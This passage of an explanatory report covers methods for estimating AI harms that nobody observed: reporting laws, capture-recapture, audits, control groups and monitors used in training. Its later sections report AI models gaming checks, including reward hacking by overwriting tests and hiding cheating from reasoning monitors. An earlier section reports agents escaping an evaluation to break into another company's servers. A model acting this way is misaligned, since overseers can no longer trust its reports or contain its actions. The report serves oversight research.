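| California, for the most advanced ("frontier") models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| EU, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU, for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Not yet applicable | Deferred to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
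| New York, for frontier models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, for frontier models | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The California deadlines come from the text of the law on Counsel Stack, and the EU wording comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review describes the EU's deferrals. The law firm Davis Polk gives New York's start date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cover Illinois.

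These laws cover different harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the American bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that does a little harm to each of a million people could stay below all of these thresholds. The EU also covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and harm to the environment.

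An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local, describes the hearing that followed. A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". According to the article, OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead.

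The same incident was reportable in Europe, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about it. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable. The AI Office may also struggle to follow up on the reports it receives. The Next Web reported that the unit with the new enforcement powers had 36 people.

A reporting duty also starts too late if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. California's 15-day reporting period runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring has less to report. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of models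 during training and evaluation. One expert quoted there thinks the cost of such rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

Nobody outside government can yet measure how well California's system works. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that legislators may receive redacted versions. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A summary of the reports will not show how many incidents went unreported. The law requires each report to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require the number of people who used the model, so readers also won't be able to calculate the rate of incidents per user from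 the reports.

Members of the public can report incidents through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Their reports could reveal what developers miss, but the office only has to review developers' reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That same month, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards.

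### Estimating harms that nobody saw

Two incomplete channels can be used together to estimate how much both miss. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a population. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Say that users' complaints identify 60 harms and a company's inspections identify 80, with 12 harms in both lists. Complaints therefore contain 12 of the 80 harms that inspectors found, or 15%. If complaints catch 15% of all harms, the total is 60/0.15 = 400. In general,

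estimated total = (harms in the first list × harms in the second) ÷ harms in both

The two lists contain 60 + 80 − 12 = 128 different harms, so an estimated total of 400 leaves 272 on neither list. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 12. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total to 379, with a 95% interval of roughly 220 to 540. Mistakes in matching records also affect the estimate. If clerks fail to notice that three of the 12 pairs describe the same harm, the overlap falls to nine and the uncorrected total rises from 400 to 533.

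The formula assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a harm in one list is no more or less likely than any other to be in the other list. Real channels often aren't. Inspectors may follow up complaints, which increases the overlap, or deliberately look where nobody complains, which reduces it. Here is the effect when the true total is 400 and the lists still contain 60 and 80 harms:

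| Harms in both lists | Estimated total | Estimated number in neither list | True number in neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 200 | 84 | 284 |
| 12 (independent) | 400 | 272 | 272 |
| 6 | 800 | 666 | 266 |

Doubling the overlap halves the estimated number of harms. The case in the first row is the dangerous one for a company looking for missed harm, because agreement between two channels looks like confirmation. The company would conclude that it had found more than half the harms when it had found only 29%.

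Channels can be dependent even if the people running them never speak to each other. Suppose 100 of the 400 harms are severe and 300 are mild. Complaints catch 45% of the severe ones and 5% of the mild ones, while inspections catch 50% and 10%. Each list then has the expected length (45 + 15 = 60 and 50 + 30 = 80). On average, 22.5 severe harms and 1.5 mild ones appear on both lists, 24 in total, so the estimate is again 200. It misses half the harms solely because severe ones are easier to find by either route.

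Separate estimates for each group correct the error:

- severe: 45 × 50 ÷ 22.5 = 100
- mild: 15 × 30 ÷ 1.5 = 300

Chandra Sekar and Deming recommended splitting the data this way in 1949, when they compared official registers of births and deaths in India with a house-to-house survey. Splitting works only if the analyst knows which characteristic makes harms easier to find. It also leaves very small overlaps. In practice the company might find one mild harm in both lists, which would give an estimate of 450, or three, which would give 150.

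The company can't tell from two lists alone whether they are dependent, because an overlap of 24 could mean 200 harms if the lists are independent or 400 if they are dependent. A third list, such as hospital records, helps. Suppose it contains 40 of the harms, of which 10 are also in the complaints, 12 are in the inspections and six are in both. If complaints and inspections were independent, about 10 × 12 ÷ 40 = 3 would be in both. The actual overlap is twice that, so the company should double its estimate from 200 to 400. This correction assumes that complaints and inspections are equally dependent for harms that never reached a hospital.

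Adding more lists does not help with a harm that cannot appear on any of them. Many of the users whose false beliefs Claude confirmed kept those beliefs, so they saw nothing to complain about. Inspectors who see only the transcript and share the belief will not object either. A thousand such cases would change none of the numbers above, so the estimate would still be 400.

### Balance checks

Some quantities have to add up, and a gap in the sum is evidence of something missing. If a bank statement shows that £50,000 left a company's account in refunds, and its AI support agent reports £46,000 of them, then £4,000 went out unreported. The company learns this without knowing who received the money or why. A balance check of this kind compares an independently measured total with the sum of the reported parts:

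missing amount = measured total − sum of reported parts

The best-studied case is methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment. Governments usually estimate these leaks by counting each type of equipment and multiplying by its average leak. Aircraft and satellites can instead measure the methane in the air, whatever its source and whether or not anyone reported it.

A simple version uses an aircraft that flies upwind and then downwind of a gas field. The field's emissions equal the wind speed multiplied by the area of the slice of air that the aircraft crosses and by the extra methane in each cubic metre of downwind air. With a wind of 5 metres a second, a slice 50 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre high, and an extra 20 micrograms of methane per cubic metre, the field emits 5 kilograms a second, or 18 tonnes an hour. If the official inventory for the field lists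 10 tonnes an hour, it is missing 8 tonnes an hour.

Real gaps are often large:

- Shen and colleagues used satellite observations in a study published in 2023, and put the world's oil and gas emissions 30% above the total that countries had reported to the United Nations.
- Sherwin and colleagues analysed nearly a million aerial measurements of American oil and gas sites in 2024. Emissions in the six regions they covered came to about 3% of the gas produced, roughly three times the government's estimate.
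- The International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2025* puts methane from the whole energy sector about 80% above what countries report. Its estimate combines satellite data and field measurements with calculations from equipment.

The three figures cover different places, years and parts of the industry, so they don't conflict. All three show a gap in the same direction, but they vary enough that its size is uncertain.

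The inventories miss so much partly because a few sites cause most of the leakage. In most of the surveys that Sherwin and colleagues examined, under 2% of well sites produced more than half of all well-site emissions. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 sites each leak 100 kilograms an hour and the rest each leak 1 kilogram, for a total of 19,900 kilograms an hour. An inspector who visits 100 sites at random has a 37% chance of finding none of the big leaks, and would then estimate a total of only 10,000 kilograms an hour, even if every measurement were perfect.

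An error in the measured total causes a proportionally larger error in the missing amount. If the wind over the gas field was really 4 metres a second, the total falls by a fifth, from 18 tonnes to 14.4, but the missing amount falls by almost half, from 8 tonnes to 4.4. An error of this size would hide a harm equal to 1% of the total.

The total also includes methane from other sources, so cattle on the same land could account for part of the 8 tonnes. Researchers can check this by measuring ethane, which usually leaks along with natural gas but does not come from cattle.

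A match between a measured total and the sum of its estimated parts is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because errors in the parts can cancel. In the *Global Methane Budget*, by Saunois and colleagues, for example, separate estimates for every kind of source in the 2010s add up to about 669 million tonnes of methane a year, while measurements of the atmosphere support only about 575 million. The excess comes mainly from natural sources such as wetlands and lakes, some of which the estimates may count twice. Someone who looked only at the global totals would conclude that methane emissions are overestimated, although the oil and gas emissions that countries report are too low.

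For AI systems, balance checks suit money, messages, files and computing time. A laboratory could compare all the data leaving its test computers with the transfers explained by its agents' approved tasks. Most of the harms in earlier sections have no total that someone could measure independently. For example, nobody can count the false beliefs in a population and subtract those that chatbot companies have reported.

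### Checking for false alarms

An indirect signal can also rise when the system has done nothing wrong. Suppose a company lets people choose between two versions of a chatbot, then finds 60 emergency visits for medicine problems per 100,000 users of version B, against 40 for version A. Sicker people may have chosen B, so the ratio of 1.5 doesn't by itself show that B caused harm.

The company can test this explanation with a negative control, an outcome that the system should not affect. Appendicitis is one, because advice about medicines doesn't cause it. If B's users also have 14 cases of appendicitis per 100,000 against 10 for A's, the groups differ in some way unrelated to the chatbot. If the same bias affects both outcomes equally, the chatbot could have caused only the remaining ratio of 1.5/1.4 = 1.07. If appendicitis were equally common in both groups, the alarm would be more credible.

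Epidemiologists have used this reasoning to expose a misleading result about flu vaccines. Jackson and colleagues followed more than 72,000 older Americans in a study published in 2006. Vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people during the flu season, but their risk was 61% lower before the season began, when there was hardly any flu to prevent. At least part of the vaccine's apparent benefit arose because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

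A negative control detects only the biases it shares with the main signal. If a news story prompted more people to blame the chatbot for their medicine problems, appendicitis cases would not show it, because people with appendicitis go to hospital whatever is in the news. Complaints about a medicine the chatbot never discusses would be a better control, provided the story made people more likely to complain about medicines in general.

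Using many controls gives a better estimate of how often a method raises false alarms. In 2014, Schuemie and colleagues tested the usual methods of drug-safety studies on pairs of drugs and outcomes with no known connection. The methods found statistically significant effects for far more than the expected 5% of pairs. After recalibrating the test with these controls, they estimated that at least 54% of the apparently significant findings in such studies were not significant.

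A badly chosen control can also lead a company to dismiss real harm. A company that gives advice about medicines might use broken bones as a control because they seem unrelated to the advice. But some drug combinations make people dizzy enough to fall. If the advice led users to take such a combination, emergency visits for medicine problems and for fractures would rise together, and the company would attribute both increases to a difference between its users.

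## What can random audits and control groups reveal?

Indirect signals reveal a harm only if it changes something that somebody already measures. A company can also look for harm directly, through random audits and control groups. In a random audit, inspectors closely examine cases chosen at random. For a control group, the company randomly selects some people to stay off the system, or on an older version, and compares them with everyone else.

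Random audits can find harms that user feedback misses because they select chats without regard to ratings. Version B of the chatbot in the first section causes 60 harms in every 1,000 chats, and users rate none of them down, so inspectors who read only badly rated chats would find none of the 60. If they draw chats at random instead, every harm has the same chance of being selected, however the user rated the chat. If they recognise every harm they read, a random sample of about 375 chats from each version gives them an 80% chance of detecting that B causes more harm than A, at the usual 5% significance level.

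### How many audits a rare harm needs

If a share p of cases are harmful, the chance that n random audits include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm occurs in one case per 1,000, then 1,000 random audits have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful case, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the harm rate gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance.

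The inspectors must also recognise the harm when they see it. If they recognise half of all harms, they need 6,000 audits for the same 95% chance, and if they recognise a tenth, they need 30,000. If a chatbot confirms a false belief that the inspectors share, no number of audits will reveal the harm. False alarms take less work to correct than missed harms. Inspectors who wrongly object to one harmless chat in 500 would flag about six harmless chats in 3,000 audits, along with three harmful ones. Rechecking those nine chats takes little time, but looking for missed harms means rereading the other 2,991.

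Finding a harm takes far fewer audits than measuring how common it is. Three harms in 3,000 audits are consistent with any rate from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the company would need to find about 100 harms, which would take about 100,000 audits if the rate is one in 1,000. If 3,000 audits find nothing, the company can be fairly confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000, which could still mean nearly 1,000 harms a day if there are a million sessions a day.

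### Auditing suspicious cases more often

Inspectors find more harm if they concentrate on suspicious cases. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 chats are harmful, and a classifier flags 2,000 chats, including 60 of the harmful ones. The company can afford 3,000 audits. It picks 1,000 of the flagged chats at random and 2,000 of the rest:

| | Chats | Chance of an audit | Harms found, on average | Weight | Estimated harms |
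|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 1 in 49 | 0.8 | 49 | 40 |

The inspectors find about 31 harms, ten times as many as they would in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing 31 by 3,000 would give a harm rate of 1%, ten times the true rate. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator from the section on patrols corrects this by adding up the weights of the harms found, and on average it gives the true total of 100.

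Weighting requires the company to know every chat's chance of being selected. It can't correct for chats that have no chance, just as it can't correct for areas that get no patrols. Inspectors who read only flagged chats would therefore miss the 40 harms in unflagged chats.

The gain in precision is smaller than the gain in harms found. The standard error of the estimated total falls only from 57 harms to 44, because most of the uncertainty comes from the chats that the classifier did not flag. In 44% of such audits, the inspectors would find no harm in the 2,000 unflagged chats they check, and the estimate would come only from the flagged ones. By the rule of thumb, the unflagged chats as a whole could still contain up to 147 harms.

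### Feedback that is biased in one region

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies how much feedback a learner needs when the feedback is unreliable in a small share of cases. Call these the hard cases, and write

- α for their share of all cases,
- ε for how far the labels in hard cases lean away from 50:50,
- γ for the average loss from being wrong about the hard cases,
- n for the number of cases the learner sees.

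There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better in the hard cases. Labels outside the hard region are coin tosses in both worlds, so they give the learner no evidence about which world it is in. Gaikwad proves that, whatever method the learner uses, its expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε²

Of n cases, about nα are hard, and κ is the most evidence one hard case can provide, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one case in 1,000 is hard and ε is 0.1, the learner needs at least 40,000 cases to reduce the loss to 1% of γ. Making the hard cases ten times rarer multiplies this minimum by ten, and halving ε roughly quadruples it.

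A learner needs far fewer labels if it knows where the feedback is unreliable. With a perfect flag for hard cases, it can label only those and take a majority vote. Gaikwad shows that log(γ/η)/(2ε²) labels are enough to reduce the expected loss to η, which is 230 labels for the same 1% target. Without the flag, a majority vote over all the labels would need about 230 million by the same inequality, because 999 out of 1,000 would be coin tosses. The flag does not make hard cases more common, so the learner still has to search about 230,000 cases to find 230 hard ones. This suits a company that can scan chats cheaply by computer but must pay people to judge them.

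Real flags are imperfect. A flag that catches half the hard cases doubles the search to 460,000 cases. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other cases, the 230 hard cases will be mixed with about 4,600 uninformative ones. Gaikwad suggests building flags by training two preference models on different data and looking for cases where they disagree, or by using a small audit to learn where a model's predictions are wrong.

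The result about flags also assumes that ratings in the hard cases differ between the two worlds, but in the model as written they don't. Raters favour the better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, and the better action in one world is the worse one in the other. Suppose flattery is better in the first world and candour in the second. With ε at 0.1, raters choose flattery 60% of the time in both worlds, so a majority vote picks flattery even in the second, where it does harm. The lower bound still holds, but more ratings don't help, even with a perfect flag. The labels have to come from people whose judgement would differ between the two worlds, such as auditors who check what happened to the user.

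Gaikwad assumes that the hard region stays the same, but also shows how optimisation can increase its share of cases. Suppose hard cases score 2 points higher than others on the learned proxy, and optimisation multiplies the frequency of each case by e for every point it scores. Hard cases then rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000. An audit of last month's version can therefore understate the harm this month's version does.

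### How people learn to ignore ads

Some harms don't show up in any single case. For example, you can't tell from one page of search results that a user is learning to ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this effect by comparing groups of users.

Simply watching two groups over time was not enough. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 10% at first and by 7% after three months. Users may have learned to ignore ads, or people may shop differently in a different season. Google's researchers found it basically impossible to correct for such changes with statistical models, so they changed the experiment:

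1. For about three months, one group sees the new arrangement of ads and the other sees the usual one.
2. Both groups then see the same ads.

During the second step, the only systematic difference between the groups is what they saw before. If the first group now clicks 3% less often, its users have learned to ignore ads.

This method produces results only after the treatment ends. To get earlier results, the researchers showed the new arrangement to a fresh random sample of ordinary users each day, for that day only. These users and the long-term group saw the same kind of page on the same day, so a difference in their clicks again came from past exposure.

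In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at a similar rate. It could rise or fall, depending mainly on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business. A short test that measured revenue would have made more ads look better.

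Facebook has run a much longer experiment. Since 2013 it has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, who see almost no ads and don't know they are in the group. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads. They offered each person a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month, and some of the offers were real. The typical user with ads wanted $31.04 to give it up, against $31.95 for users without them, a difference that could easily be chance. This was despite the group with ads having spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, which might suggest that ads made it worse.

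The survey covered only people who still used Facebook, so it would miss anyone the ads had driven away. Several of the researchers also worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. Even so, the result shows that researchers with a control group still have to choose which outcome to measure. Comparing the same two groups by time spent and by the value people place on the service led to different conclusions.

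### Twitter's ranking and its users' judgements

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets, than when the newest tweets came first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users what they thought of the tweets. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each user judged both sets, mixed in random order, and so served as their own control.

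The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that a random tweet from the algorithm's feed would seem angrier than a random one from the newest-first feed about 63% of the time.

| What users judged | Algorithm compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
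| Hostility to the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm was slightly better than the newest-first feed at choosing tweets people wanted, but worse at choosing political tweets they wanted. Engagement data alone would not have revealed this. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but largely by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

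The study measured reactions to individual tweets at one moment, so it can't show whether the reactions last. The volunteers were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Later experiments with feeds

Newer experiments have changed people's feeds for weeks or months. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 US election with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers randomly gave each person an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed or one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People who had the engagement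 feed saw more hostility between the parties. Yet it did not significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared, so a company tracking only those actions would not have detected the harm.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. That is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X. People also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, so a company that judged the new rankings by those reports would have rejected them.

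In a third experiment, whether an effect appeared depended on the choice of control group. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Before the experiment, some users had been on the algorithmic feed and others on the newest-first feed. The table shows how many believed afterward that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable.

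| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to newest first | Assigned to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Algorithm | 22.4% | 23.4% |

Switching X's feed algorithm on shifted users' opinions, but switching it off made no clear difference. People disagree about whether the shift was a harm, but engagement rose along with it, so X's feedback signal gave the company no reason to investigate. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was switched off. They can't rule out that people who had chosen the newest-first feed react differently from those who hadn't. If their suggestion is right, a company that tests for harm by removing a system from some existing users may find nothing, because the system has already affected the control group that loses it.

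### When the effect spreads to the control group

A control group measures the difference between people with and without a system. If the system also affects the people without it, the difference is misleading. Suppose 5% of people in a town believe a medical falsehood. Using a chatbot adds 2 percentage points to a person's risk of believing it. Hearing it from others adds up to 6 more, in proportion to the share of the town that uses the chatbot:

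| | Nobody uses it | Half use it: non-users | Half use it: users | Everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who believe the falsehood | 5% | 8% | 10% | 13% |

If a trial gives the chatbot to half the town, the two halves differ by 2 points, but giving it to everyone would add 8. Testing more people in the town would only measure the 2-point difference more precisely.

Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half use AI to write their applications. If 60 of them get jobs and 40 of the others do, the AI appears to raise a person's chances by 20 percentage points. But if all 200 used it, there would still be only 100 jobs, so the average chance would be 50%, the same as if nobody had used it.

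On social networks, spillover can also happen through the people who write the posts. In a small trial, nearly all authors still write for the old algorithm. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them fully, because authors would have a reason to change what they post. Milli and colleagues point out that if Twitter's algorithm had already led people to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in the newest-first feed too, so comparing the feeds would understate the algorithm's full effect.

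### Randomising whole regions

If a company randomly assigns whole towns, most people who influence one another are in the same group. In the example, 13% of people would believe the falsehood in towns where everyone has the chatbot, against 5% in towns where nobody has it, which is the full 8-point effect. If a tenth of people's contacts live in towns of the other kind, the figures become 12.4% and 5.6%, and the measured effect falls to 6.8 points. The company can also give the chatbot to half the people in some towns and to nobody in others. It can then measure the spillover separately by comparing non-users in the two kinds of town, of whom 8% and 5% believe the falsehood.

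This design needs many more people, because residents of one town tend to resemble each other. With m people in each town and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample is worth

number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. If ρ is 0.01, 20 towns with 1,000 people each are worth about 1,820. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same towns raises this only to about 1,980, and it can never pass 2,000. More precision requires more towns.

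Regional trials can also detect harm to people who never use the system, if someone measures it. For example, assigning self-driving cars to whole cities and surveying all residents could reveal that the cars splash pedestrians, which a trial that assigns cars to individual passengers and surveys only those passengers would miss. Hohnhold and colleagues note a similar gap in their own method, which assigns users at random and so does not capture effects on advertisers and publishers. If a harm reaches every region, such as a change in what authors worldwide write, there is no unaffected region for comparison.

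### Harms that are slow or shared

A trial also misses harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. A company can keep a small control group for years, as Facebook does, but that group is still exposed to changes that affect everyone. If ads gradually changed which products companies make, people with and without ads would find the same products in the shops, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the change.

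The timing of a trial matters as well as its length. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. In the model, engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rises in about a third of the months. A trial lasting a few weeks could easily find the opposite of the usual effect.

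If the control group uses an older version, the comparison can't reveal harm that both versions cause. Comparing versions A and B of the chatbot would reveal the 40 extra harms per 1,000 chats that B causes, but not the 20 per 1,000 that both cause. An audit of version A could reveal those 20, and so could a comparison with a control group that uses no chatbot.

### Withholding a benefit or continuing a harm

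A control group may miss a system's benefits, and the group that uses the system may be harmed by it. Medical researchers usually justify this by equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which group will do better. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who received a placebo did better than those who received the drugs, even though giving them a placebo could have seemed unfair.

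If evidence of harm becomes strong enough during a trial to end equipoise (uncertainty about which option is better), the company should stop the trial early. But repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, that chance is about 14% when there is no real difference, so trial designers usually require stronger evidence at the early checks.

If a system seems likely to help, a company can eventually give it to everyone and use a lottery to decide who gets it first. But the control group disappears when the last people join, and the company then loses the chance to find harms that take longer to appear. Keeping a small group back for longer limits how many people miss out, though 0.5% of Facebook's users was still about 14.5 million people.

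When people already use a system that may be harming them, the safest experiment is to withdraw it from a random group, because this exposes nobody new to the suspected harm. However, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect in this kind of comparison. Giving the system to new people might reveal more, but would deliberately expose them to it.

Consent is harder to obtain in some designs than in others. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment agreed to take part, and an ethics committee approved the experiment. Facebook's users did not know which group they were in, so this knowledge could not affect their answers. In a regional trial, a company can ask its users for consent, but it cannot realistically ask every pedestrian. Random audits may require strangers to read private conversations, unless a model reads them instead, as in Anthropic's study.

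## What happens when a monitor's readings feed back into training?

Audits and control groups can show a company what harm its system does, but they protect nobody until the company acts. Suppose auditors find that version B of the chatbot causes 60 harms per 1,000 chats. The company can withdraw B or train it on the auditors' verdicts. Training rewards B for anything that makes the auditors object less. B might stop giving bad advice about medicines, or it might keep giving it with more convincing explanations, and the auditors' figures would improve either way. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* describes the same dilemma for AI systems that deceive their developers. Leaving known misbehaviour in a model may be unsafe, but training on the detector may favour deception that the detector misses.

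### Choosing the best of many candidates

A monitor can become misleading even if no system adapts to it. Suppose a company measures the safety of 100 candidate models and releases the one with the best reading, where

reading = true safety + noise

In this example, safety and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the average candidate scores 0. The table gives all values in standard deviations of true safety.

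| Candidates | Best reading | Expected true safety of that candidate | What a perfect monitor would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half the variance in the readings is noise, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck. The company still gets a safer model than it would by choosing at random, but the monitor overstates the gain by a factor of two. If the company requires a true score of at least 3 before release, a model with a reading of 3.55 appears to qualify but has only about a 4% chance of meeting the requirement. If a second monitor has independent noise and wasn't used to choose the model, its reading for that model would average 1.77.

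Selection does more damage when the errors are large and systematic. Suppose one of the 100 candidates is no safer than average but has a habit, such as reassuring the inspectors, that adds 6 to its reading. It will usually win, and the expected true safety of the winner falls to about 0.2. Training can try far more than 100 variations, so it is more likely to come across such a habit.

### Errors that a model can learn

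*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared random and systematic monitor errors in training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote programs and could earn full marks by overwriting the function that tested them. The researchers penalised it whenever a monitor flagged its work. One monitor was a larger language model acting as a judge, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The model still learned to cheat in most runs. Simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time worked as well as the real ones or better, although they were no more accurate at the start.

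The rewards help to explain this. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and we can set the penalty at 3 as well. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

- cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- an honest attempt, which succeeds 35% of the time: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns the model more reward than cheating as long as the monitor catches at least 75% of the cheating. A monitor with random errors keeps catching 90%, because the model has no pattern to exploit. The judge's errors did have patterns, and as the model trained under its penalties, the share of cheating programs followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly linked to the judge's mistakes, so no single trick explains the judge's failure.

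When a monitor's readings feed back into training, a good reading at the end is weak evidence of how the model behaves. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model on programming problems with one visible test. The model could cheat by writing code that passed only that test. Their monitor cut the model's written reasoning short, asked for an answer at that point, and checked how often it matched the final answer. An early match was suspicious because a cheating model can give its final answer from the start. One version of the monitor cut the reasoning at five points, and the other cut it at one.

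| Monitor | Median suspicion score in all three runs | Share of final answers that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| One cut | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

The runs with each monitor differed only in their random starting points. In the bad runs, the model learned to begin with generic planning, which pushed the cheating past the part the monitor checked. Zhou and Tao could tell the runs apart because they also ran hidden tests that weren't used in training.

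### The Gemini 4 Argon training run

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. Google reported in October 2026 what happened when training interfered with this kind of monitor. In a run described in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

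- Wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Even a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could have caught at most 64% of shortcuts by the end, down from 89% at the start.

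This was one small run, and it didn't lead to a production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

A small amount of such pressure may do no detectable damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a similar accident, in which automated graders saw the reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) of several models during training. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to keep reasoning out of grading.

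### Keeping a monitor in reserve

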